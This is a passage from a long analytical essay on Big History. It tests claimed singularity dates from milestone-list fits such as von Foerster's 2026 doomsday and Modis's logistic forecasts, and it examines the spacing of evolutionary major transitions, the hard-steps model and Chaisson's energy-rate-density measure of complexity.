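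A list written from the standpoint of a different year gives a different date for the singularity. The Technology Liberation Front's imagined list for 1906 runs from the printing press to radio and has five intervals. With the exponent set to 1, the equation gives a final date of about 1914 for this list. Although the list is imaginary, it shows that the equation can place the singularity within a decade of the year in which a list is compiled.

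Adding AI to the canonical list has a comparable effect. Korotayev's equation predicted that the next milestone after 1995 would come about 17 years later, in about 2012. By Modis's count, it came in 2023. Because the interval was longer than predicted, the new fit moves t* from 2029 to 2047. The fitted singularity was 29 years away in 2000 and still 24 years away in 2023.

### The record so far

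The oldest calculation, by Henry Adams in 1909, used no list of milestones. His phases of human thought shorten because he assumed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. Starting from a mechanical phase that ran from 1600 to 1900, he calculated that thought would reach its limit in 1921. His alternative date of 2025 comes from extending the mechanical phase to 2000, which makes the later phases 20 and about 4.5 years long. The result depends on the unit of time. In months, the original mechanical phase lasts 3,600, the electrical phase 60 and the final phase fewer than eight, so the limit would have come in 1905, four years before Adams made the calculation.

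In 2001, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko calculated a singularity date of 1981 from a series of evolutionary milestones. According to Korotayev, Grinchenko interpreted the period after 1981 as a slowdown.

| Author | Published | Data | Calculated date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1919 (written in 1909) | Phases of thought | 1921, or 2025 | Both past |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population | 13 November 2026 | Past; about 8.3 billion people |
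| Taagepera | 1976 | World economic output | 2005 | Past |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | Milestones | 1981 | Past when published |
| Modis, exponential fit | 2002 | Canonical milestones | New milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 | Modis counted none of them |
| Panov | 2004 | Biospheric revolutions | 2004 | Past |
| Korotayev | 2018 | Both lists of milestones | 2027 and 2029 | Still to come |

Modis's exponential belongs in this table because it implies a final date, although an exponential in calendar time would have none. He plotted complexity against the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on) rather than the calendar year, so the exponential means that each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, about 47 per cent in his fit. Modis calculated that the next intervals would last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Even an endless series of such intervals adds up to only about 25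 years, so counting from the Internet in 1995, all future milestones would arrive by about 2020. His exponential is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that this pattern would put more milestones into 2025 than into the whole twentieth century.

Some of these failures count less than others, because several authors, including Panov and Grinchenko, never claimed that anything would become infinite on the date they found. But a fitted hyperbola has no valid value after t*, so it cannot describe what happens after that date. Once the date has passed, someone has to refit the curve, which usually produces a later date, or explain why the trend has ended.

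### The thirteenth of November 2026

Von Foerster made the most precise prediction and had the best data. The title of his article in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", named the day. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), his calculation gave 2026.87 with a margin of about five and a half years, and he picked the day within that range because it was a Friday the thirteenth and his birthday.

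He and his colleagues had used 24 estimates of world population, Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) reports. They reasoned that people differ from fruit flies in a jar. Crowding holds flies back, whereas people who can talk and cooperate become better at overcoming nature as their numbers grow. In Korotayev's simplified version of the equation, the population in millions is

N = 215,000/(2027 − t).

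This gives 1.7 billion people for 1900 and 3.8 billion for 1970, both close to the real totals. It gives 8 billion for 2000, when there were about 6 billion, and more than 30 billion for 2020.

The break is clearer in growth rates. The population on this curve grows by 1/(2027 − t) in year t, which is 1.6 per cent in 1963 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at over 2 per cent in 1963 and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to 24 Chasa's *Учени предсказали края на света за 13 ноември 2026 г* (2026).

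Commentators give different dates for when the equation failed. Korotayev puts the start of the divergence in the early 1970s, while The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) says that population fell behind the forecast around 1993. Both can be right, because when growth stopped keeping pace with the hyperbola in the 1970s, the population was already above von Foerster's original curve, and the curve took about two decades to catch up.

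When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, von Foerster's native city, scheduled a "Doomsday Conference" for 12 and 13 November on the limits of forecasting. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) described the old article as a warning about overpopulation, not a prophecy. The News International reported a Professor MacEachern's suggestion that von Foerster, a former stage magician, had performed a kind of trick by putting careful science under an absurd title to draw attention to a serious problem.

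The objections demographers raised at the time also apply to milestones. According to Kosmo, they pointed out that a population's doubling time cannot shrink without limit, if only because a pregnancy takes nine months. Inventions also need time to spread, so a law under which they eventually arrive daily must break down at some stage. Vesti.bg quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who judged that von Foerster and the biologist Paul Ehrlich had been right about the past but wrong about the future.

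This matters for the milestone fits because the case for a hyperbolic law was stronger for population than it is for the lists. The population data consist of counts and estimates, the curve fitted almost two thousand years of them, and its designers proposed a mechanism. Yet the equation gave no sign of the change that began within about fifteen years of its publication. As child mortality fell, families had fewer children, especially in cities and where contraception was available.

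### The singularity as an inflection point

Korotayev, by contrast, thinks von Foerster did discover that a pattern of growth which had lasted for millennia was about to end. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so growth is no longer hyperbolic and now follows something like a logistic curve. Korotayev dates the change to about 1973, some fifty years before the calculated singularity. By analogy, he expects the milestone rate to stop accelerating a few decades before 2027 or 2029, and believes the slowdown has already begun.

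Others who work with these lists share this view. Panov began studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth soon after he calculated his date. The physicist David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, treats history as a logistic learning curve, with only half of the discoveries made by the inflection point. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation) and expects three more because the curve is symmetrical. He attributes the slowdown to costlier energy and limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the growing expense of maintaining the environment.

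Growth can continue after a slowdown in this sense. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* considers growth "at a more relaxed rate of change", with less stress for people and organisations. A slower pace would have advantages, because rapid change makes equipment obsolete early, encourages short-term investment and leaves little time for testing. Change has slowed before, in the early universe, and Korotayev (2024) has tried to quantify that pattern in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*.

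An inflection point is more plausible than a literal infinity, but the fitted hyperbola does not support it, because a hyperbola has no inflection point and accelerates right up to t*. The idea that the trend bends before then comes from outside the fit, mostly from population data. It is also hard to distinguish the two futures using the lists. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the cumulative complexity in Modis's data could be the first half of a logistic curve or a series of events that culminates in a singularity.

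The last few intervals are only weak evidence of a slowdown. Although 45 years is hardly shorter than 50, the 45-year interval ends just before the list was compiled, and a later compiler might insert or drop an entry there. If AI counts as the next milestone, the following interval is 28 years, so the milestones have started to arrive faster again, though more slowly than Korotayev's equation required.

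### Modis's forecasts for 2033 and 2050

Modis is the only one of these authors who used the inflection reading to forecast dates for individual milestones. He fitted the complexity added by each milestone with the slope of a logistic curve,

f′(x) = Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))·(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))],

where x is the milestone's number, M the total complexity that will ever accumulate, α the steepness and x₀ the midpoint. The result is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at x₀. Since he defines added complexity as one divided by the interval (times a constant), each value on the curve can be turned back into a waiting time.

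In 2002 Modis put the midpoint of the logistic curve at milestone 27.89, which he dated to about 1990. A goodness-of-fit test gave the logistic a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent, so the data were compatible with both. Four years later, Modis wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". He prefers the logistic mainly because he believes all natural growth eventually meets a limit.

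That principle does not specify where the limit lies, as Modis's own population forecasts show. He obtained a ceiling of 9 billion people by fitting a logistic curve to the twentieth century. Fitting one to the two thousand years since the birth of Christ gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, to be reached by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. He also predicted that Internet use would level off at 72 per cent of people in the United States, 67 per cent in the European Union and, for the time being, 33 per cent in the rest of the world. Internet use has since passed all three levels.

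Modis has also revised his milestone forecasts. His logistic curve of 2002 gave 38, 45 and 69 years for the next three intervals. Counting from 2000, he forecast milestones for about 2038, 2083 and 2152. In 2006 he instead counted the 38 years from the Internet milestone of 1995, which gives 2033. He repeated that date in his twenty-year update and described the milestone as a possible cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

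In 2025 he decided that AI had arrived in 2023, ten years ahead of the forecast. The interval of 28 years falls between the 38 years of his logistic curve and the 13.4 of his exponential. It is somewhat closer to the logistic in both years and proportion, so he could fairly claim that his preferred curve had done better. But he chose the milestone and its date himself, and the result depends on those choices. If he had counted social media, which he groups with AI, as a separate milestone around 2008, the exponential's prediction would have been correct for the first time.

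When Modis refitted the curve to include the new milestone, using the list that begins with fire, the midpoint fell about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, at roughly 2015. This put the peak about 25 years later than his earlier estimate of around 1990. He now expects the next three milestones in 2050–2052, 2085–2092 and 2142–2163.

In his latest article, Modis suggests that the milestone around 2050 will combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor did together. AI's complexity depends on when that milestone comes, so if it came in the 2030s, AI's contribution would be larger than he now forecasts and the peak could move forward again.

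## The major transitions of evolutionary biology and their spacing

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which lists eight major changes in the history of life. They wanted to explain how some living things became so complex, and they chose the changes by a stated criterion that does not involve dates. Their list is therefore a better test of acceleration than a general chronology. If the intervals between these changes also shrink by a steady rule, the habits of list makers are a less likely explanation for the pattern.

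### The eight transitions

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a major transition mainly as a change in the way living things store and transmit information. They also noticed that in many of the eight transitions, units that could once replicate on their own became able to replicate only as parts of something larger. Mitochondria, which supply energy in complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only inside their hosts. Similarly, genes stopped replicating separately when they joined into chromosomes. A cell copies a whole chromosome at once, so one gene can no longer easily replicate faster than the others.

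Twenty years later, Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut the list to seven. He treated chromosomes as a late phase in the origin of the first cells, and sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus that make up animals, plants and fungi. One reason he no longer counted sex separately was that mating pairs do not become parts of a larger unit or produce new mating pairs as offspring. He counted the origin of plastids, the structures in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, as a separate transition because they arose much later than mitochondria, in cells that were already eukaryotic.

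| Transition in 1995 | Place in the 2015 list | Date (millions of years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules → molecules in compartments | First cells | 4,400–3,500 |
| Separate genes → chromosomes | Part of first cells | 4,400–3,500 |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme → DNA and proteins | Genetic code | 4,400–3,500 |
| Simple cells → eukaryotes | Eukaryotes | 1,900–1,030 |
| Asexual clones → sexual populations | Part of eukaryotes | 1,900–1,030 |
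| (not listed) | Plastids | 1,900–1,030 |
| Single cells → animals, plants, fungi | Multicellularity | 800–600 (animals) |
| Solitary animals → colonies with sterile castes | Animal societies | about 150–100 |
| Primate societies → human societies with language | Societies with language | 1.8–0.08 |

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the first oceans at 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, the earliest evidence of life at 4.1 to 3.5 billion and the earliest evidence of eukaryotes at 1.9 to 1.6 billion. But *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) points out that early eukaryote fossils may belong to extinct side branches. The oldest fossils from the group that includes all living eukaryotes are only 1.06 to 1.03 billion years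 old. Eukaryotes, sex and plastids must all have evolved by then.

The dates for animals follow Watson's *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), in which the main multicellular groups diverge around 800 million years ago and large animals appear some 60 million years before the Cambrian. The date for colonies is a rough figure for early termites and ants. Language leaves no fossils, so its date depends on what counts as a sign of it. Szathmáry traces its beginnings to *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to the earliest artwork, from around 80,000 years ago.

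### Whether the intervals shrink

The intervals in the next table are based on central dates of 3,800, 1,800, 1,200, 700, 125 and 0.2 million years ago. The last column gives the shortest and longest intervals that the date ranges allow.

| Interval | Length (millions of years) | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| First cells to eukaryotes | 2,000 | 1,600–3,400 |
| Eukaryotes to sex | 600 | 0–900 |
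| Sex to animals | 500 | 200–1,300 |
| Animals to colonies | 575 | 450–700 |
| Colonies to language | 125 | 100–150 |

The intervals shrink overall, from two billion years to 125 million, but the three in the middle are about equal, and the dating errors are large enough to put them in any order. Replacing sex with plastids, as in the 2015 list, changes little because the same limits apply to both.

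The beginning of the series does not fit a steady acceleration. The first three transitions on the 1995 list happened within at most 900 million years, so the two intervals between them average at most 450 million years. The next interval lasted at least 1.6 billion years.

The milestone lists follow a more specific pattern, in which each event is a few times as old as the next. The major transitions fit this pattern poorly, since colonies are about 600 times as old as language. Modis's canonical list has seven milestones in that gap, including the first primates, stone tools and the domestication of fire, but biologists count none of them as major transitions. The biologists' list therefore gives some support to the claim that intervals have shrunk, but hardly any to the claim that they shrank according to a single rule.

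Removing language from the list of transitions eliminates the shortest interval and leaves one long interval followed by three of similar length. The latest remaining transition is more than 100 million years old.

Leaving out colonies has a similar effect, and there is good reason to omit them when tracing human origins, since people do not descend from termites or ants. On the human line of descent, the interval from the first animals to language is about 700 million years, longer than either of the two intervals before it. The list shows a late acceleration only if it includes both insect and human societies.

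### Repeated origins and missing dates

A sequence needs one date for each transition, but several transitions happened many times. Szathmáry counts more than twenty origins of multicellularity, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate of more than forty. The table uses the date for animals because they are our ancestors. A botanist might prefer the date for land plants, and someone interested in the earliest case would choose a much older date.

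Colonies with sterile castes evolved separately in termites, ants, bees and naked mole-rats. Plastids may also have a second origin. The amoeba *Paulinella* independently took in a photosynthetic bacterium, about 60 million years ago according to Szathmáry and 90 to 140 million years ago according to Mills and colleagues.

Szathmáry calls *Paulinella* a "limited transition" because it has the usual features of a major one but has not led to a vast range of descendants (biologists know of only three photosynthetic species). He adds that some limited transitions may still diversify over the next few billion years. Requiring a vast range of descendants biases the main list against recent transitions. One that happened ten million years ago has had little time to diversify, so it will not make the list, however important it eventually becomes. The list has few recent entries partly because of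 this requirement. Language seems to be an exception, since only one living species has it.

### Criticism of the category

In "The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution" (2011), the palaeobiologists Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson objected that the eight transitions do not form a natural group. Some join small units into larger ones, others change how organisms pass on information, and no single theory covers both. If the transitions are of different kinds, the intervals between them do not measure the pace of any one process.

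Szathmáry replies that nobody claimed that every transition has every feature. He considers combining two themes, inheritance and cooperation, "a feature rather than a bug". He reasons that anything that evolves by natural selection must both multiply and inherit, so it would be surprising if all the major transitions affected only one of these abilities.

Language is the hardest case for Szathmáry. Villages do not reproduce as units, as bodies or bee colonies do, and he concedes that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in the purely biological sense. He argues that they qualify in another way, because language lets unrelated people negotiate a division of labour, grandmothers resemble a non-reproductive caste, and groups with more successful customs can spread at the expense of others.

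Other biologists avoid the problem by keeping only one of the two themes. Matthew Herron, who reviews attempts to revise the framework in *What are the major transitions?*, counts an event as a major transition if it produces a new kind of evolutionary individual. According to Mills and colleagues, his list adds colonial animals, such as the Portuguese man o' war, and close partnerships between species, but leaves out human societies. The most consistent version of the category therefore includes no event from the last few million years.

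The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell raised a different objection in "Major problems in evolutionary transitions" (2016), arguing that the framework overlooks changes in metabolism. The most important of these was the rise of oxygen produced by photosynthesis, without which most complex life could not exist. They argued that Szathmáry's revision did not solve this problem, even though it listed the origin of plastids as a separate transition.

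Watson cites traces of oxygen from as early as 2.9 billion years ago, well before it built up in the atmosphere. Adding photosynthesis of this kind as a transition at that date would split the two-billion-year interval before eukaryotes into 900 million and 1.1 billion years. This would remove the slow start that did most to make the series appear to accelerate.

### Information as the only criterion

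Richard Coren's *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998) applied the other theme, information, to the whole history of the universe. Modis reprints Coren's list of 13 "critical transitions" with their dates, and Kurzweil also plotted it. In order, the transitions are the Big Bang, the first simple cells, the spread of eukaryotes, mammals, apes, hominids, the genus *Homo*, archaic *Homo sapiens*, modern *Homo sapiens*, villages, writing, printing and digital computing.

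The transitions are spaced very regularly. Each is between 3.6 and 7 times as old as the next, with an average of about 4.5, so they would form an almost perfect line on Kurzweil's axes. However, six consecutive entries, from mammals to modern humans, are the ranks of our biological classification: class, superfamily, family, genus, species and subspecies. Each group lies within the one before it, so it cannot be older. A list of the same ranks for any beetle or orchid would also appear to close in on the present.

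The last two entries fit because Coren counted their ages from the year 2140. Printing is then 695 years old and computing 195, a ratio of 3.6. Counted from 2000, they would be 555 and 55 years old, a ratio of ten.

Modis fitted a logistic curve to Coren's dates and put its midpoint at about 1860. He called its agreement with the midpoint from his own list, around 1990, exceptionally good but fortuitous. Every interval on Coren's list is shorter than the one before, so the dates show no sign of a turning point. The fitted midpoint falls within the last interval, the 500 years between printing and computing, and a somewhat different curve could have placed it in the future.

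In 2016, the biologist Michael Gillings, with Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp, argued in "Information in the Biosphere" that digital technology is bringing about another transition, comparable to the origin of DNA or language. They wrote that digital information grows exponentially, replicates with high fidelity and recombines almost without limit, and that artificial intelligence can turn it into action, much as a body expresses its genes. They thought digital information might compete with biological information or merge with it into a kind of superorganism.

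This is a reasonable candidate by the information criterion. Including it also makes the acceleration look dramatic, because the interval after language is then about 200,000 years, compared with 125 million before it. But the criterion does not explain why writing and printing, which Coren counts, are missing. People can also still reproduce without computers, so the loss of independence that marks the earlier transitions has not happened. And it is hard to see how anyone could judge the importance of a change a few decades old if nobody can yet tell whether *Paulinella* will prove important.

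### The hard-steps model

A model from astrophysics predicts a quite different spacing for the most important events in evolution. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the time evolution takes depends on biology, so Carter saw no reason for the two to be so similar.

Carter considered three possibilities. If evolution typically produces intelligent life much faster than a star burns out, we should expect the Sun to be younger than it is. If it typically takes about as long as the star lasts, the match between the two times is an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred the third, that it typically takes far longer than any star lasts. Intelligence then appears on very few planets, and where it does, it must appear before the star dies and will probably appear late.

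This is an observation selection effect, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where every step needed to produce them succeeded. The dates of those steps are therefore weak evidence of how long the steps usually take.

Carter attributed the delay to a few "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes a hard step as one that is against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose that a planet is habitable for a time T and that n such steps must happen in order, with a constant chance λᵢ per year that step i occurs once the previous one has. The probability density for a wait of length tᵢ is

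λᵢ·e^(−λᵢtᵢ).

If the average wait, 1/λᵢ, is much longer than T, the exponential factor stays close to 1 throughout the planet's habitable life. The step is then about equally likely at every moment. The chance that all n steps succeed in time is approximately

λ₁λ₂…λₙ·Tⁿ/n!.

This is tiny, but among the planets that succeed, every combination of waits that fits into T is about equally likely, and the λs cancel out. The n waits and the time left over at the end all have the same average, T/(n + 1), so step k happens on average at

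kT/(n + 1).

In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall confirmed this even spacing with a model in which each step takes on average a thousand times longer than the planet lasts.

Surprisingly, a harder step does not take longer. Robin Hanson, the economist who fitted growth modes to world output, illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the person opens all five, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours, which is also about how much time is left at the end.

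Watson assumes that Earth is habitable for about 5.7 billion years and that 80 per cent of this time had passed when humans appeared. The last of n steps should come after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 0.8 when n is 4. The average interval is 5.7/5, or 1.14 billion years, so the four hard steps should fall about 3.4, 2.3 and 1.1 billion years ago and in the present. These dates are reasonably close to those of the first life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans. The match is weak evidence, though, because each of the earlier dates has a standard deviation of roughly a billion years in the model.

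The estimated number of steps also depends on when the Earth stops being habitable. Carter assumed that it would remain habitable for as long as the Sun shone steadily, about ten billion years in all, and arrived at one or two hard steps. Later climate models predicted that complex life could survive for only about another billion years, and he raised his estimate to five or six.

Hard steps that fell at their average dates would form a horizontal row on Kurzweil's axes. A proponent of acceleration could accept this but reply that milestone lists also include many easy steps, which might well come faster as life grows more complex. The model applies only to steps that are unlikely within a planet's lifetime, so it does not cover the intervals between farming, writing and steam engines. But if the model is right, the greatest biological events do not belong to a series with shrinking intervals,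 and a curve through both those events and the steam engine combines two different processes.

Hanson and Watson have both used the major transitions as candidates for hard steps. Mills and colleagues call this a category error, because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not choose their transitions for being improbable or necessary for humans. Watson now largely agrees. Several of the transitions occurred close together before the first bacteria, which would be very unlikely if more than one of them were hard. A step that happened many times also cannot have been very improbable.

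Mills and colleagues compiled the candidates from eight publications, which each propose between two and ten hard steps. The five most popular are life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Hanson and Watson had proposed even spacing as one of the criteria for choosing candidates. To the extent that people applied this criterion, the even spacing reflects their choices and is not evidence for the model.

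### Rare luck or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's question by fixing the number of steps and using the dates to estimate how long each step would normally take. Their main model has four steps: life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. They initially assumed almost nothing about the waiting times, giving equal probability to every tenfold range from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated these probabilities with the dates, correcting for the selection effect by dividing the likelihood of the observed dates by the chance that all the steps would occur while the Earth is habitable.

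The dates rule out very fast steps, which would have happened sooner, but not very slow ones, because observers will always find that the steps leading to them happened in time. Before taking the dates into account, the group gave an 18 per cent probability to waiting times that would make the chance of intelligence evolving on Earth better than 1 per cent. Afterwards, that probability fell to 0.03 per cent. The group concluded that intelligent life is probably extremely rare.

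The exact degree of rarity depends largely on the starting assumptions, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. The dates fit a typical wait of a trillion years as well as one of a trillion trillion, so the result depends on the longest wait one allows. Reversing the conclusion in a three-step version would require ruling out waits of more than about 40 billion years, a limit they consider unrealistic. Even then, only a tenth of the probability would go to waiting times that gave intelligence a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving.

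Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested the assumption that the chance of each step stays constant. In one version, land vertebrates and then intelligence became possible only after oxygen had risen, which made faster steps more plausible. Even then, more than 60 per cent of the probability went to waiting times that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. The "self-indication assumption", a different principle of reasoning about observers, would overturn the result because it gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, and so favours steps that succeed easily. They decline to adopt it because it would also make almost any theory with enough observers look probable.

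Mills and colleagues question whether there are any hard steps at all. The usual evidence for them is that each happened only once, but they describe several ways in which a fairly likely event could look unique:

- Other lineages may have made the same step and died out. If *Paulinella* had lived and vanished a billion years ago, nobody today would recognise it as a second origin of plastids.
- The first lineage to make a step may have occupied the available niche and kept later ones from succeeding.
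- A step may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, changed the atmosphere in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. In their view, eukaryotes and animals evolved when conditions such as the level of oxygen allowed it, and the waits depended on slow changes in rocks, oceans and air. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already objected that an explanation of this type must account for the timing of eukaryotes and other transitions as well as of intelligence, and they considered rare chance events the simplest explanation.

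Neither account gives much support to a single law of acceleration. In one, the dates are mostly luck, and in the other they depend on the chemistry of a particular planet. A proponent could still argue that because life produced the oxygen, one biological change prepared the way for the next. But this feedback took hundreds of millions of years to work and has no obvious counterpart in the history of technology.

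Watson combines the two accounts. He adds periods to the model during which the next step is impossible because the planet is still changing. If these delays add up to Δ, the average date of the last step becomes

(nT + Δ)/(n + 1).

With a total delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit for Earth falls from four hard steps to between two and three. One of these steps is the appearance of humans, and Watson's preferred candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes.

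Telescope observations may eventually show which account is closer to the truth. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres like Earth's should be so rare that astronomers will almost certainly never find one. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop such an atmosphere, provided they stay habitable long enough. Because oxygen can also form without life, Watson recommends looking for it together with methane, a combination that would strongly suggest a thriving biosphere.

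## Energy flow and complexity thresholds as measures of cosmic evolution

The milestone lists and the major transitions both depend on someone deciding which events count. A physical quantity that anyone could measure in a galaxy, a tree or a city would avoid this problem. If that quantity had risen ever faster, the evidence for acceleration would not depend on how people compile lists.

The best-known candidate comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures a system's complexity by the energy flowing through each gram of it. In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, Solis counts Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* among the original core texts of Big History. Korotayev and LePoire cite it when they write that energy flow should show patterns related to the trend in the milestones.

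### Energy per second and per gram

Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, starts from the fact that stars, plants and cities all need a steady flow of energy. A star without fusion collapses, and an animal without food dies. The total flow cannot measure complexity, because the Sun would then outrank every living thing. Chaisson therefore divides it by mass:

energy rate density = energy flow per second ÷ mass.

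He gives the result in ergs per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so 10,000 of these units equal one watt per kilogram.

The Sun emits about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, which gives a value of 2 in Chaisson's units, ergs per second per gram. An adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts. For a 65-kilogram person, that is 2 watts per kilogram, or 20,000 in Chaisson's units. This is the average for a sedentary day, and someone who fasts and lies still all day uses about 12,000. Gram for gram, a person therefore uses 10,000 times as much energy as the Sun, which is bright only because it is so massive.

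Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, lists six averages and the ages at which he plots them.

| System | Age (billions of years) | Energy rate density |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Earth's air and upper ocean | 4 | 75 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

The 2014 paper keeps these values except for the Milky Way's, which falls to about 0.1 because the mass now includes dark matter. It also gives 150,000 for the human brain, about a million for a car and 27 million for a Boeing 747. Chaisson has since applied the measure to countries and cities in *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (2022).

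Chaisson's graph plots energy rate density on a logarithmic vertical axis against time on a linear horizontal one. Each system appears at the time its kind originated, and the points rise towards the present. He calls the curve exponential and takes it as a sign that evolution has sped up. He does not derive a singularity from it, because he thinks chance plays too large a part in evolution for anyone to predict where the curve is heading.

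### Hearts, sugar cane and jet engines

Energy flow per gram often fails to rank things sensibly by complexity. Among mammals, Chaisson finds that it falls slowly with body mass, roughly as M^(−0.2), so an elephant a million times heavier than a shrew should have about a sixteenth of the shrew's value. He explains that large animals have more specialised cells, each of which needs less energy. But specialised cells are usually a sign of greater complexity, so in this case the measure moves in the wrong direction.

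His own figures contain other odd results. Maize and sugar cane score 22,500, slightly more than a person. A star of ten solar masses scores between 600 and 4,000, depending on which element it is fusing, so it scores higher than the average plant in most of its stages. He estimates that the human heart uses 15 watts. A heart weighs about 300 grams, so its value is about 500,000, more than three times that of the brain and equal to that of human society.

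Machines have even higher values. A hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram and draws 1,500 watts reaches 30 million, slightly more than the Boeing. A computer chip that passes 100 watts through a gram of silicon reaches a billion, several thousand times the value for a brain.

Some big historians would rank machines separately because people design and build them, unlike stars and animals. Chaisson rejects this because he thinks it places humanity outside nature. He accepts that a jet aircraft may be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, and asks why even vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers should be less complex than living things when they do jobs no body can do. He adds that the measure does not indicate intelligence.

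He replies that the other cases are outliers, which are common in nature. He argues that the simplest members of one category can be expected to overlap with the most complex members of the category below, and that only the averages need to rise. This is a reasonable defence of a rough correlation, but he does not allow rival measures the same exceptions. He dismisses the number of genes as a measure of complexity partly because an apple has about 57,000 and a human about 22,300, yet this anomaly is no worse than sugar cane ranking above humans on his energy measure.

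Testing energy rate density as a measure of complexity requires an independent way to rank complexity. Chaisson defines complexity as the intricacy, complication, variety or involvement among a system's connected parts, and energy rate density measures none of these directly. He once wrote that the Galaxy was as complex as life in a tide pool or a tropical forest. He now considers it simpler than almost any living thing, partly because of its low energy rate density. If judgements of complexity can be revised to fit the measure, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the measure is right.

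### Metabolic rates from bacteria to elephants

The middle of Chaisson's graph, from the first photosynthesis to mammals, depends on metabolic rates. *Mean mass-specific metabolic rates are strikingly similar across life's major domains* (2008), by Anastassia Makarieva and colleagues, compared 3,006 species at rest, from bacteria to elephants and from algae to young trees. Although the heaviest weighed about 10²⁰ times as much as the lightest, the averages for the major groups all fell between 0.3 and 9 watts per kilogram (3,000 to 90,000 in Chaisson's units). Makarieva and colleagues suggested that natural selection favours this range because it is close to an optimum for living matter.

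Bacteria are billions of years older than mammals, so a measure that rises with evolution should be far lower for bacteria. *Life's Energy and Information*, a later paper that Makarieva co-wrote, applies this evidence to Chaisson's estimates and finds no systematic large-scale change in energy use per gram over biological evolution. The steps it disputes include a tenfold rise from single-celled organisms to plants.

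The arithmetic behind that step is doubtful. Chaisson got his value of 900 by dividing the energy that photosynthesis captures worldwide by the mass of living vegetation, about nine-tenths of which is forest. He gives algae the same value, as the starting point of plant evolution, because they convert about the same small share of sunlight as vegetation in general. But energy flow per gram depends on the mass of the organisms as well as the share of sunlight they convert. By his account, nearly half of the world's photosynthesis takes place at sea, while more than 99 per cent of the living mass is on land. Marine algae must then use some fifty times the average per gram, or about 45,000. That is higher than the value for the average mammal and twice the value for sugar cane, which is at the top of his plant series.

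Chaisson rightly insists on comparing like with like. An animal can use ten times as much energy when it runs as when it rests, so comparing a running lizard with a resting cat is meaningless. Studies of resting animals with similar mass and body temperature show that mammals use 5 to 20 times as much energy as reptiles, a difference that fits within Makarieva's thirtyfold range.

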